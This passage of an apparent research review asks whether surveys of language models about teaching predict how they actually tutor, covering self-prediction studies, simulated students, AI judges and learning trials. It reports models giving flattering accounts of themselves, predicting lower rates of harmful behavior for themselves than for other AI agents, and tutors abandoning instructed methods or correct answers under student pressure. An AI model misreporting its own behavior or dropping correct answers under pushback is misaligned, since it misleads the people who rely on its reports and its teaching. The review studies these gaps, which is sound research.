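The similarity between the survey and the outcome probably helped most. Both measured the model's preferences, and only the format of the answer changed. The model didn't have to carry out its choice, and no one objected to it. By the standard of compatibility, this is close to the best case for a survey, yet the largest models still chose something other than their top option in up to four in ten cases.

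To run a similar test on a teaching survey, a researcher could estimate a model's utilities for a hint, a similar worked example, a question and the full solution, then ask it an open question about what a tutor should do for a student who has failed twice. Agreement would show that the preference doesn't depend on the letters "A" and "B," but not that the model gives the hint when it tutors.

*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* describes ConflictScope, a system that generates situations in which two values conflict and compares a model's multiple-choice answers with its free replies to a simulated user. In the free replies, models shifted away from protective values such as harmlessness and toward personal ones such as the user's autonomy. Withholding an answer for the student's own good is closer to a protective value, and giving students what they ask for is closer to respecting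 their autonomy. If the same shift occurs in tutoring, a forced-choice survey will overstate how often models guide students instead of giving them the answer.

### Models trained to predict their own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict specific replies rather than describe their own traits. They showed a model a prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as whether a number would be odd or even, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The model couldn't write out any reasoning before its prediction. In a separate conversation, they had the model answer the prompt and checked whether the answer matched the prediction.

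Without special training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behavior, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement may only mean that GPT-4o had learned a pattern any observer could learn. To test that, the researchers trained one model to predict itself and a different model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. This is the best evidence that a model can have information about its own behavior that isn't available to an outsider.

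They also took a model that had learned to predict its own behavior and trained it to imitate another model's answers in certain situations, without giving it any descriptions of its new behavior. Its answers in other situations changed too, and its predictions changed to match. So later training doesn't always make a model's account of itself out of date.

These models are from 2024, and their successful predictions were about short answers. They failed to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and training them to predict their own behavior didn't make them better at related tasks that require self-awareness.

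A survey item for a tutor could use the same format. It would show the model a dialogue in which a ninth-grader asks for the third time what x is, and ask whether its next reply would state the value. The item closely matches the behavior, and a researcher can check the prediction against the model's actual reply. But accuracy alone would be misleading, because if a tutor states the value in 5% of its replies, a model that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time and misses every reply that does.

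Asking a model to predict its next reply saves a school little effort, because getting the actual reply also takes one request. Self-prediction would save real effort only over a long conversation, where it is least likely to work because the model would have to predict both its own replies and the student's. If it were right about each turn 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would be right about all ten turns of a ten-turn conversation only 35% of the time.

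### Choices that were easier to predict than the reasons for them

Self-reports can also be partly right. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, and to name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither option was better on all four. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, safety, durability and adherence (whether patients keep taking the drug). The researchers tested four small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5-mini, each with and without extended reasoning.

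To find out what drove the choices, they fitted a formula to each model's answers on 400 problems in each subject:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is A's level on an attribute minus B's, and each b is that attribute's apparent weight. The constant b₀ allows for a general preference for A or B. Suppose b₀ is zero and the weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, two levels worse on safety, and otherwise equal. Efficacy contributes +1.5 and safety −2, for a total of −0.5, so the model should choose A about 38% of the time. It will probably choose B because B is safer.

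On 100 new problems in each subject, the formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute a model named matched the one the formula identified only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches mean little, because two attributes can matter almost equally. The named attribute differed from the formula's 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in importance, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart.

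In 314 cases where the formula and the model identified different attributes, the researchers removed the information about one attribute and asked again. Removing the attribute identified by the formula changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the one named by the model changed it 36% of the time. The model's stated reasons therefore weren't arbitrary, but its earlier choices were a better guide to what affected its decisions.

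A tutor's explanation of why it gave the answer might be similarly useful when one reason clearly outweighs the others. A researcher could vary how often the student has failed and asked, and how much time is left, then fit a formula to what the tutor does. The formula might predict new cases well, but it would be based on recorded tutoring, not a survey.

Tim, a researcher who posted an interim note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, also predicted behavior from behavior. He used models' replies to 43,960 questions, each written to set two values against each other, such as "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint." An AI judge had scored how strongly each reply expressed each value. He gave every value a strength, θ, for each model, so that, apart from an adjustment for slanted questions, the chance that value 1 beats value 2 is

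1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − θ₂))

The strengths predicted the winning value in new comparisons 88% of the time for xAI's Grok-4 but only 62% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Grok-4 had much firmer preferences than some other models. Its strengths for dramatic craft and narrative restraint differed by 7.10, which implies that it would choose craft over restraint 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, the difference was 1.73, which implies 85%.

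Tim then had an AI agent hold longer conversations with four models whose preferences had been easier to predict. On 20 pairs of values, the strengths predicted which value a model would favor better than chance, and large differences were the most likely to persist. The strengths predicted how two models would differ for some pairs of models but not for others. This suggests that single replies may help predict how a model behaves in long tutoring sessions, at least when the habit is strong. But the evidence comes from replies that a judge graded, not from the models' descriptions of themselves.

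A teaching survey might detect a strong habit that a model already has, for instance if its developer has trained it heavily to withhold solutions. It would be less useful for models that guide some students and give others the answer, which are the ones a school most needs to know about.

### When the survey and the behavior share a conversation

A survey can also appear to predict behavior because it has changed that behavior. A language model generates each reply from all the text before it, including its own earlier answers. If it has just rated itself as firm under pressure, the most natural continuation is a reply that stands firm. In a new conversation, the model doesn't have that rating to influence its reply.

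Suppose two models each give in to 40% of pleading students, but model A rates its firmness 5 out of 5 and model B rates its firmness 3. If students plead in the same conversation as the questionnaire, A may give in only 10% of the time while B continues at 40%. The survey then seems to rank the models correctly, but in new conversations both still give in 40% of the time.

This probably explains why self-ratings predicted sycophancy in Kocielnik and colleagues' study only when both came from the same conversation. Serapio-García and colleagues presented every questionnaire item separately, so their models couldn't have been matching earlier answers. The correlation they found came from the shared personality prompt.

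A model's account may not match its behavior even when both occur in the same conversation. Freedman and Toni's models named the decisive attribute right after choosing, in the same line of text, and that attribute matched the formula 61.0% of the time. When the models scored each attribute in a fresh conversation, the highest-scoring one matched 61.3% of the time.

A company could use the effect by placing the model's own answers about teaching at the start of every tutoring session, where they would work as part of the system prompt. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, adding a detailed ranking of values to the system prompt brought models' behavior 14% closer to that ranking. But GPT-4o still broke the Socratic method in a fifth of its turns when its prompt told it to teach that way, and the model's own answers may have no more effect than that instruction did.

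## How far simulated students and AI judges reflect real tutoring

Most of the tutoring in the studies so far involved a simulated student, an AI judge, or both. A model may treat simulated and real students differently, so a survey could predict how it tutors one group but not the other. Simulated lessons, like surveys, therefore need to be checked against real tutoring.

### Simulated students and their mistakes

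*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,900 online chats in which a trained human tutor helped a middle school student with a math problem. For each student turn in the 382 test chats, the researchers gave a language model the real conversation up to that point and had it write the student's next message. They then compared that message with the one the student had actually written.

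They scored each simulated reply from 0 to 1 on seven measures. The first three check whether the simulated reply does the same kind of thing as the real one (such as answering or asking for information), whether it is right when the real one is right, and whether it contains the same error when the real one is wrong. Two more compare the replies' meaning and wording. Another estimates how likely the tutor's real next message would be after the simulated reply, but every method scored about 0.2 on it.

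The last measure concerns learning. A separate model estimates how much each reply changes the student's apparent mastery of each skill. The researchers sort these changes into five groups, numbered 0 to 4, and calculate

similarity = 1 − (sum of the differences in group number) / (4 × number of skills)

If a real reply puts two skills in groups 4 and 2, and the simulated reply puts them in groups 3 and 2, the similarity is 1 − 1/8, or about .88. Scores on this measure look high partly because even unrelated replies would average about .6.

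| How the researchers made the simulated student | Same kind of act | Right or wrong together | Same error | Change in mastery | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | .50 | .59 | .02 | .81 | .55 |
| Prompt with a personality profile | .53 | .60 | .03 | .81 | .57 |
| Prompt with a similar real chat | .51 | .60 | .03 | .81 | .59 |
| Prompt for a reasoning model | .58 | .59 | .01 | .84 | .60 |
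| Prompt with a summary of the same chat | .51 | .68 | .19 | .81 | .60 |
| Small model trained on real replies | .67 | .57 | .07 | .88 | .74 |
| The same model, also trained on the measures | .68 | .58 | .05 | .88 | .74 |

The two trained students in the table are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and they beat the much larger GPT-4.1 on most measures. But no method reproduced real students' mistakes well. When a real student made an error, the simulated student with a plain prompt made the same one 2% of the time. Even with a summary of how the real student behaved in that chat, the figure was only 19%.

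The prompted students were slightly better than the trained ones at matching whether the real student was right or wrong, mainly because both they and the real students usually answered correctly. They also wrote too much. Real students averaged about four words per message, while students prompted with a similar chat averaged eleven. When a tutor suggested entering the answer, one real student wrote "yes" and a simulated one wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

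These scores may understate how realistic the simulations are. Real students are unpredictable, so a second real student wouldn't match the first one's replies perfectly either, and Scarlatos and colleagues don't know the highest achievable score. This unpredictability less easily explains the differences in overall behavior. Prompted students gave too many correct answers, asked for information too often, and too rarely just acknowledged a message or wandered off topic. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring math coded 190 of the turns, and their results mostly followed the same pattern.

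This matters because much of a tutor's skill lies in how it responds to mistakes, and a prompted student may make too few mistakes, or the wrong ones. The violation rates that Nkambou and colleagues found with Struggling Sarah and the other two simulated students could be higher or lower with real students for that reason alone.

Each simulated reply followed a real conversation, so the comparison also can't show how a simulated student reacts to a different tutor. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* treats this reaction as a separate requirement. A simulated student can sound convincing and still understand everything after one vague hint, which would make every tutor look good. The review also warns of simulated students who only pretend to be confused or who reveal an answer they weren't supposed to know.

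Some studies test their simulated students much less thoroughly. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) matched each message from a simulated child to the most similar message from a real child on the same question. The average similarity was .449, which the paper interprets as on-topic but not a copy. Being on topic is weak evidence that a simulated child talks like a real one, particularly when the comparison uses only the closest real message. The paper also treats a similarity below .70 as a sign that a conversation has moved on to something new.

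### Does the choice of simulated student change the ranking?

Tests with an unrealistic simulated student might still rank tutors correctly. *EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) tested this on a small scale. A simulated student answered difficult multiple-choice questions, discussed each one with an AI teacher for five rounds, and answered again. The teacher couldn't see the answer options, so it couldn't name the right one. The table shows how many percentage points each of three students gained with each of three teachers on 198 science questions.

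| Student | Taught by Llama 3.1 70B | Taught by Qwen 2.5 72B | Taught by Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.6 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The teachers ranked in the same order with all three simulated students, but how much each teacher helped varied by student. Llama's teaching looked nearly twice as effective with one student as with another. Simulated students may therefore be better for ranking tutors than for estimating how much a particular tutor will help.

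This is only mild support, because the three teachers differed a lot in ability and some of the gaps were still small. With Qwen as the student, second and third place were four questions apart. All the students were also language models, so they could share a preference for teaching that wouldn't help a person. They could read the whole dialogue during the second test, so the gain measures how useful the dialogue was as notes, whereas a human student would have to remember it.

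### Real students often ignore the tutor's question

*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* examined more than 9,000 chats from nine collections. An AI judge rated how well the tutor guided the student and how far the student went along with the guidance, which the paper calls uptake. An uptake score of +1 means the student answers the tutor's questions and tries the suggested steps, and −1 means the student ignores them and sets the agenda.

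| Chats | Guidance (1 to 5) | Uptake (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| MathTutorBench | 3.97 | .80 |
| Human tutors with simulated students | 3.70 | .75 |
| Human tutors with real students | 3.02 | .76 |
| AI tutors with simulated students | 3.60 | .59 |
| Khan Academy's AI tutor, selected chats | 4.05 | .68 |
| AI tutor for university English writing | 2.43 | .36 |
| AI tutor for university science and engineering | 2.86 | .30 |
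| General chatbot in a university AI course | 1.67 | −.02 |
| Chatbot for university math materials | 1.41 | −.07 |

The first four rows come from collections that researchers use to develop or test tutors, and the other five from chatbots that real students used. Students mostly cooperated in the first group, but in the second they often skipped the chatbot's question and asked for what they wanted, except in the selected Khan Academy chats.

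The real students in the third row cooperated about as much as the simulated ones, but they had human tutors. The paper suggests that ignoring a person feels rude, whereas ignoring a chatbot has no social consequences. Age and setting could also explain part of the difference, because the students with human tutors were schoolchildren working on an assigned problem, while most of the other real students were at university.

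Scarlatos and colleagues took the real student replies they used from the same collection as that third row. A simulated student that copied those replies perfectly would therefore behave like a child talking to a human tutor, and might be far too cooperative for testing a chatbot. Researchers would need to train it on students' messages to AI tutors instead.

Chatbots that guided more tended to get somewhat more uptake. Within three of the five real-world collections, the rank correlation between guidance and uptake was between .20 and .33. Guidance may increase uptake, but a cooperative student may also make it easier for a tutor to keep guiding. In one of the science and engineering chats, the chatbot guided well until the student demanded the answer, then gave it.

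Students sometimes have good reason to ignore a chatbot's guidance. A student who has spent hours on a problem may need a direct answer, and one who changes the subject may know better than the chatbot what they need to learn. A low uptake score doesn't distinguish these students from those who want their homework done for them.

The general chatbot in the table is GPT-4o-mini in StudyChat, a collection of real conversations that Lee and colleagues analyzed. It nearly always gave an explanation or a solution. They also found that after a complete solution, students most often asked the chatbot to write something else (29.7% of the time), while after an explanation they most often asked a conceptual question (40.5%). The chatbot's replies may not have caused this difference, because students with different aims probably ask for different kinds of help. However, some association remained within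 each broad type of request that the researchers examined.

*Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found hints, questions or similar support in 31.7% of chatbot turns in everyday conversations, whereas Lee and colleagues classified only 2.3% of StudyChat replies as hints or prompts to think. The two figures don't conflict, because the users and coding rules differed, but a percentage of "scaffolded" turns means little without the definition used.

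### Where AI judges go wrong

An AI judge can give a tutor credit for a question that the tutor then answers itself, as in the earlier dialogue about supercritical fluid. Zhao and colleagues trace this leniency to the judge's instructions, which told it, when in doubt, to mark a leak but not to withhold credit for scaffolding.

They argue that the leniency doesn't distort their main comparison, between groups of students, because it raises both groups' scores equally. That defense wouldn't work for a school comparing tutors. Suppose two tutors each guide properly on 50% of turns, and one of them also answers its own question on another 20%. A judge that gives credit for half of those extra turns would score that tutor 60% and the other 50%. Scoring more turns would only make the false difference look more certain.

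AI judges can also exaggerate real differences. *ExplainRoute* (2026) tested a programming tutor that adapted its replies to an estimate of what the student understood. Three teaching assistants from an introductory Java course rated 200 replies using the same rubric and information as an AI judge. The judge rated the adaptive tutor 1.70 points higher than a version without the estimate, while the assistants rated it 0.74 points higher. Many of the assistants' ratings were near the top of the scale, which may have narrowed their gap. Neither the judge nor the assistants rated the adaptive tutor reliably higher than simpler tutors that always used the same strategy.

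*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Eight people who had tutored math for an average of almost three years rated the quality of tutoring replies, and their ratings had a rank correlation of .71 with an AI judge's. At that correlation, the tutors and the judge would agree about 75% of the time on which of two replies was better. That is good enough to compare averages over many replies, but not to decide whether a particular reply was good.

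In EducationQ, education experts agreed with the AI evaluator's analysis of teaching 78% of the time. If each judgment was a choice between two dialogues, guessing would have produced 50% agreement, so 78% is roughly halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, two people agreed with 78.9% of the judge's uptake scores, but they could see each score before deciding and might have agreed less often if they had scored the chats themselves. The judge's ratings of guidance were tested more strictly, against replies that humans had already labeled, and correctly separated good replies from bad ones in 93.8% of cases.

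How much an AI judge has to decide also matters. According to Ai2, one of the research organizations behind TutorMoments, teachers first decided what each moment in the test called for, by majority when they disagreed. The AI judge then only had to identify what the tutor did, which left the hardest question to the teachers.

### Agreeing with experts without predicting learning

Even an AI judge that agrees with experts may not identify the teaching students learn most from. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of real math lessons from American fourth- and fifth-grade classrooms. Trained raters had already scored videos of the same lessons. Each teacher also had a value-added measure, which estimates how much more their students learned in a year than similar students were expected to.

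They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares lessons two at a time. Without ties, it equals

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that both measures put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau has a direct connection to the earlier bet. The share of pairs in the same order is C / (C + D), which equals (1 + τ) / 2. If τ is .2, the lesson that the model rates higher comes from the teacher whose students learn more in 60% of pairs. If τ is −.2, this happens in only 40%, and a school would do better to choose the lower-rated lesson.

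Ratings from the models that agreed most with the trained raters didn't agree more with the learning measure, and in many cases they were more negatively related to it. Having the models reason before rating made no measurable difference. The models' ratings also agreed more with each other than with the human ratings, and a model's ratings of different aspects of teaching were more strongly correlated than the humans' were. The models seem to share a general impression of good teaching that influences every rating.

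Hardy and Kim tried two ways of combining several AI judges. One gave more weight to models that had done well on tests of pedagogical knowledge, and the other counted only the lessons on which three models gave the same rating. Both methods often worsened the relation between the ratings and learning, especially for ratings of how teachers dealt with students' errors. If judges share a mistake, their agreement makes it look more credible. Contreras found that models' self-ratings matched AI judges' ratings more closely than people's, which raises a similar concern about surveys.

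The choice of model accounted for only about 7% of the variation in error and the choice of prompt for about 2%, although the estimate for prompts was very uncertain. Particular combinations of model, lesson and aspect of teaching accounted for much more.

The learning measure also has weaknesses. It covers a teacher's whole year, while the models saw only part of one lesson, in writing, which isn't enough for anyone to predict a year's learning very well. But this noise should weaken the relation for every model, and it doesn't readily explain why agreeing with experts didn't help. The study also covers human teachers in front of a class. AI judges might be better at rating a short written exchange with one student, because the transcript contains everything the tutor did.

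### What students learned

Few studies of AI tutors measure learning directly. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* sorted 88 studies by the strongest claim about students that each supports.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| Quality of a component or single response | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching | 49 |
| Effect on a later task or on the conversation | 17 |
| Learning by real students | 9 |
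| Learning that lasted or transferred to new material | 1 |

According to the review, these aren't failure rates, because a paper about simulated students may not have been intended to measure learning. The levels describe the type of claim, not the quality of the research, so a careful study of teaching quality can be better than a sloppy trial. Still, only ten of the 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy measured whether people learned.

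Data from ordinary chatbot use is a poor substitute for a trial. Students in StudyChat's course took three exams without AI, so Lee and colleagues could check whether those who had received more direct help did worse. Beyond students' earlier results and the kinds of messages they sent, the amount of help explained only one or two percentage points of the variance in scores. The association was not statistically significant for any of the three exams. But hardly any students had received mostly hints, so the help varied little between students.

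*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial. In it, 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, took a practice test for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. Each then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test without help.

People with AI tutors raised their scores by 6.15 percentage points more than people who watched videos (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21). On a 27-question test, that is between one and two more correct answers. The difference is about 0.38 standard deviations of the gain in scores, so if gains follow a bell curve, a random person with an AI tutor would improve more than a random person who watched videos about 60% of the time.

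AI and human tutoring had nearly the same effect. Human tutoring came out 0.58 points ahead, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points ahead to 1.03 behind. Northcutt and colleagues had decided to call the two equivalent if this whole interval lay within 4.09 points of zero. This limit is generous, because an AI tutor could lose about three-fifths of the benefit of human tutoring and stay within it. The actual interval is much narrower, allowing a loss of about a third at most. They couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal section alone.

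In the trial, Northcutt and colleagues used six simple rules to check each conversation for good practice, such as asking for an explanation or letting the student try before showing a solution. Experts separately compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems. Some models that did poorly on these measures still produced gains comparable to those from human tutors. So even a survey that perfectly predicted the conversation scores might not have identified the tutors people learned most from.

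The conversation rules were crude, because a tutor got full credit for doing something once in an hour. Practice may also have mattered more than the quality of the dialogue. In the math section, people whose tutors replied faster sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more improved more. The trial had no group that practiced alone, so some of the benefit credited to AI tutors could have come from spending an hour practicing GRE problems. Handshake AI, the company that ran the study, tested people immediately afterward, so the results don't show how much they remembered a month later.

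Other trials find that the design of the tutor matters. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, several controlled studies found better learning when the AI's help was structured or adapted to the student. In one of them, which ran for five months in a high school, students whose practice problems adapted to them did better on an unaided final exam than students who got a fixed sequence. But the tutor Ruffle&Riley increased engagement without a significant short-term advantage over reading. Long-term access to Khan Academy's tutor also didn't by itself lead students to use it for much tutoring.

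Students who score higher while practicing with AI may not do better on a later exam without it. The clearest example is a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools. Students practiced math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version designed to give hints and withhold answers, or only their usual books and notes. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hint-giving one than with books and notes alone. When they then took an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same.

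So there is good reason to care whether a tutor gives away answers, although withholding them only prevented the harm and didn't raise exam scores. A company that tracked only practice results would have concluded that the ordinary chatbot was much better than no AI.

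## Why the studies differ, and what a direct test on tutoring needs

Correlations between what models say and what they do range from about zero to .67 in the studies so far, but the studies compared different things. Contreras compared 25 models with each other, which is the only kind of comparison that helps a school choose a tutor. Serapio-García and colleagues compared 2,250 prompts given to the same model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared situations. They asked each model how often it would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, then checked whether the model did so most in the situations where it had predicted the highest rates.

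| Study | Asked | Observed | Match | Tested | Scored by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | What to do in a described lesson | Real tutoring sessions | Close | 86 human tutors | AI | .25 |
| Autenrieth | Choices between teaching scenarios | Nothing | None | 1 model | Nobody | Consistent answers, prediction untested |
| Lee and colleagues (OpenLearnLM) | Replies to three student situations | Single written teaching tasks | Fair | 7 models | AI | .04 or .62, depending on which published scores are right |
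| Jiang and colleagues (EduGuardBench) | Choice of good teacher replies | Replies to improper requests | Poor | 14 models | AI | No consistent relation |
| Nkambou and colleagues | Nothing, but a prompt assigned the Socratic method | Simulated tutoring | Close | 1 model | AI | Method broken in 21% of turns |
| Contreras | General habits | Replies to 20 prompts | Fair | 25 models | People and AI | .09 across models |
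| Han and colleagues | Personality | Psychology tasks | Poor | 12 models | Fixed rules | 52% of significant relations in the expected direction |
| Google Research | Agreement with a statement | Advice in situations built from it | Close | 25 models | AI | No reliable relation |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Personality, under a set prompt | Posts under the same prompt | Fair | 4 models | Software | .67 across prompts |
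| Blandfort and Pawar | The model's own rate of an act | That rate, in nine tests | Loose to exact | 9 models | Rules and AI | .04 to .24 across situations |

Only Thomas and colleagues and Nkambou and colleagues observed whole tutoring conversations, and neither asked a language model what it thinks about teaching.

### Closer questions help, but not because models know themselves

Poor compatibility is the obvious explanation for weak prediction, and Blandfort and Pawar tested it most directly. They varied how much a model knew about the situation before it predicted its own behavior. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general," and tried predicting each model from what the other models did. (Three of the nine models took part both with and without extended reasoning.)

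| Basis of the prediction | Average of nine tests | Giving in to pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction about itself, from a description | .04 | .03 |
| Model's prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | .24 | .37 |
| Model's prediction about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | .28 | .43 |
| Average behavior of the other models | .53 | .67 |

Showing the exact questions raised the correlation from .04 to .24, so a closer match helped. But questions about AI in general predicted behavior at least as well, and the other models' behavior predicted it much better. The extra detail seems to have helped the models judge the situations rather than themselves.

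A narrow survey item about teaching could have the same weakness. Any capable model may predict that tutors give in more often to a student with a test in ten minutes. Such predictions would correlate positively with tutoring behavior across situations, but they wouldn't help a school choose between two tutors.

Other results also suggest that a close match isn't enough. Google Research built its situations from the survey statements and still found no reliable relation. When Contreras used only the four prompts written for each habit, the average correlation was .01, but this is weak evidence because each model had so few ratings on those prompts.

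### Similar answers and noisy outcomes

Near-identical answers are probably a bigger problem for surveys about teaching than for other surveys. Attitude scores in OpenLearnLM were close together, while recent models' win rates on MathTutorBench varied greatly. So the models' tutoring performance differs, but their survey answers may be too similar to predict those differences.

Models may also behave alike on some choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. All 20 had similar preferences, which leaves few differences between models for a survey to predict. But similar answers can't explain Contreras's result, because the self-ratings in that study differed consistently from model to model and still predicted almost nothing.

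Forced choices may spread out the answers, but they also make a model choose when it has no clear preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. The survey predicted forced choices in specific situations substantially better when models could give neutral survey answers, which let the researchers exclude weak preferences. When models could also abstain in the specific situations, they abstained so often that the correlation fell to about zero or below. A tutor always has to send the student some reply, so a teaching survey could allow neutral answers without the problem of models abstaining when they tutor.

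Noise in the outcome measures explains less of the difference between the studies. The human ratings that Contreras collected were noisy enough that even a perfect questionnaire would have correlated with them at only .55 to .78, depending on the habit, but the actual correlations averaged .09. Noise could matter more in a study that scores each tutor on one or two short sessions.

### What prompts and post-training can explain

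A system prompt can greatly change how an AI tutors, but it can't affect survey answers collected without it. GPT-4o broke the Socratic method about three times as often with no teaching prompt as it did with new instructions before every reply, so one survey score couldn't have predicted both rates.

Prompts can also make different models more alike. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) counted question marks in 2,376 tutor turns. Three models that normally asked questions at different rates became more similar under a prompt based on the philosopher Hegel's theory of recognition. Even then, their rates ranged from .35 to 1.01, so the choice of model still mattered.

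This explanation fits the strong result from Serapio-García and colleagues, who used the same personality prompt for the questionnaire and the posts. It doesn't account for the weak results from Contreras, whose models had no tutoring instructions to override their default behavior. Mahajan and colleagues also report that putting a model's stated preferences into the system prompt didn't reliably make its choices match them.

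Post-training might change how a model describes itself without changing its behavior to match. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training and found that their personality ratings varied 40% less afterward. The models also rated themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. But Han and colleagues gave the behavioral tasks only to post-trained models, so they couldn't tell whether post-training had changed behavior too.

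Post-training probably changes how a model tutors. When Northcutt and colleagues scored AI tutors' conversations with real students for six good practices, the scores clustered by developer, and no developer's range overlapped another's. The most likely reason is that each company trains its models differently. Post-training therefore seems to affect tutoring as well as self-description, but it is unclear whether it moves both in the same direction. Finding out would require measuring both before and after a change in training.

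### Agreeing costs nothing

Kaiser's point that agreement is easy may apply to models too. Endorsing guided discovery in a survey takes no effort, but practicing it in a lesson means refusing a student's request. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* notes that the helpfulness models learn can conflict with guiding students gradually.

The best evidence for this explanation is how much behavior changes under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from almost always withholding solutions from unprepared students to almost never doing so. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models gave flattering accounts of themselves, predicting rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Their predictions were more accurate when they only had to say which of two situations would produce more of the behavior, with a correlation of .22 instead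 of .04. That format doesn't require a model to state a rate.

Pressure from users can't be the whole explanation, because surveys also predicted poorly where nobody applied it. The users in Google Research's situations were undecided, and most of Contreras's prompts were ordinary requests. For tutoring, though, the most likely problems seem to be that survey statements are too easy to agree with and that the answers are nearly identical. A test can address both by asking harder survey questions and comparing the answers with how the AI behaves toward students who pressure it.

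### A test that nobody has published

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that gave the same models both a survey about teaching and a multi-turn tutoring test, then related the results. OpenLearnLM comes closest, but each of its teaching tasks asks for only a single reply. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* codes studies by features such as whether the tutor tracks what the student knows and whether the study measured outcomes, but it has no category for what a model says about teaching.

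A direct test would start by pairing each survey item with an act that coders can count:

| Survey item | Coded act |
|---|---|
| If a ninth-grader ignored two hints and asked for x a third time, how likely would you be to state it? | Share of such requests after which the tutor states x |
| After two failed attempts, would you give a smaller hint or work a similar problem? | What the tutor does first after two failures |
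| Would you be more likely to give the answer to a student who is upset or to one with a test in ten minutes? | Difference in leakage between the two kinds of student |

Autenrieth has published scenarios that a researcher could narrow in this way. The researcher should also ask each question about AI tutors in general, to see whether a model's answers about itself add anything beyond its general answers. The survey and the tutoring must be in separate conversations, since earlier answers can influence later replies.

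Each model should tutor under several system prompts and take the survey under the same ones. One prompt should not mention teaching, because many students use a general chatbot like the one Lee and colleagues studied. Another should ask for Socratic teaching, because a test without it could miss important differences between models. In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (de Souza, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek taught programming to beginners. Six human judges found them similar at teaching with examples or analogies, but DeepSeek scored lower than the other two under the Socratic method.

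The simulated students should press every tutor equally hard for the answer. *SIT-Eval* (2026) does this by planning the student's actions in advance and recording at each turn whether the student followed the plan. In this test, the student might make an error, ask for the answer, claim to be out of time and then ask twice more. Some students should also show that they have mastered the material, as in the SHAPE test by Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), so that a tutor can't get the best score by never answering anything.

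Researchers also have to decide beforehand whether to count leaks by turn or by dialogue. In *SocraticRepair* (2026), a test of programming tutors, GPT-4o gave away the solution in 7.4% of turns and a specially trained tutor in 1.9%, a fourfold difference. The gap was smaller when counted by dialogue (33% and 13%, a 2.6-fold difference), partly because the trained tutor's dialogues were longer. Dialogues of a fixed length would avoid this problem.

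Coders shouldn't see the survey scores or the models' names. A coder who knows that a model strongly endorsed guidance may be more likely to count its ambiguous questions as guidance. Shi and colleagues hid the AI teachers' identities from their human experts for a similar reason.

With 85 models, three prompts, 20 dialogues per prompt and ten turns per dialogue, the test would produce 51,000 tutor turns, far too many for people to code. An AI judge could code them all if people checked a large sample. The check is necessary because, on one of the five habits Contreras measured, self-ratings agreed much more closely with AI judges than with people. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025) found that AI models recognized explicit moves, such as restating what a student said, much better than moves that depend on the social situation in a classroom.

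### Does the survey add anything?

The survey also has to beat predictions that cost almost nothing. A school could guess how a model tutors from who made it, since the tutors that Northcutt and colleagues tested clustered by developer, or from its score on a general benchmark. A partial correlation measures how well the survey predicts tutoring among models of equal general ability:

partial correlation = (r_st − r_sa × r_ta) / √((1 − r_sa²) × (1 − r_ta²))

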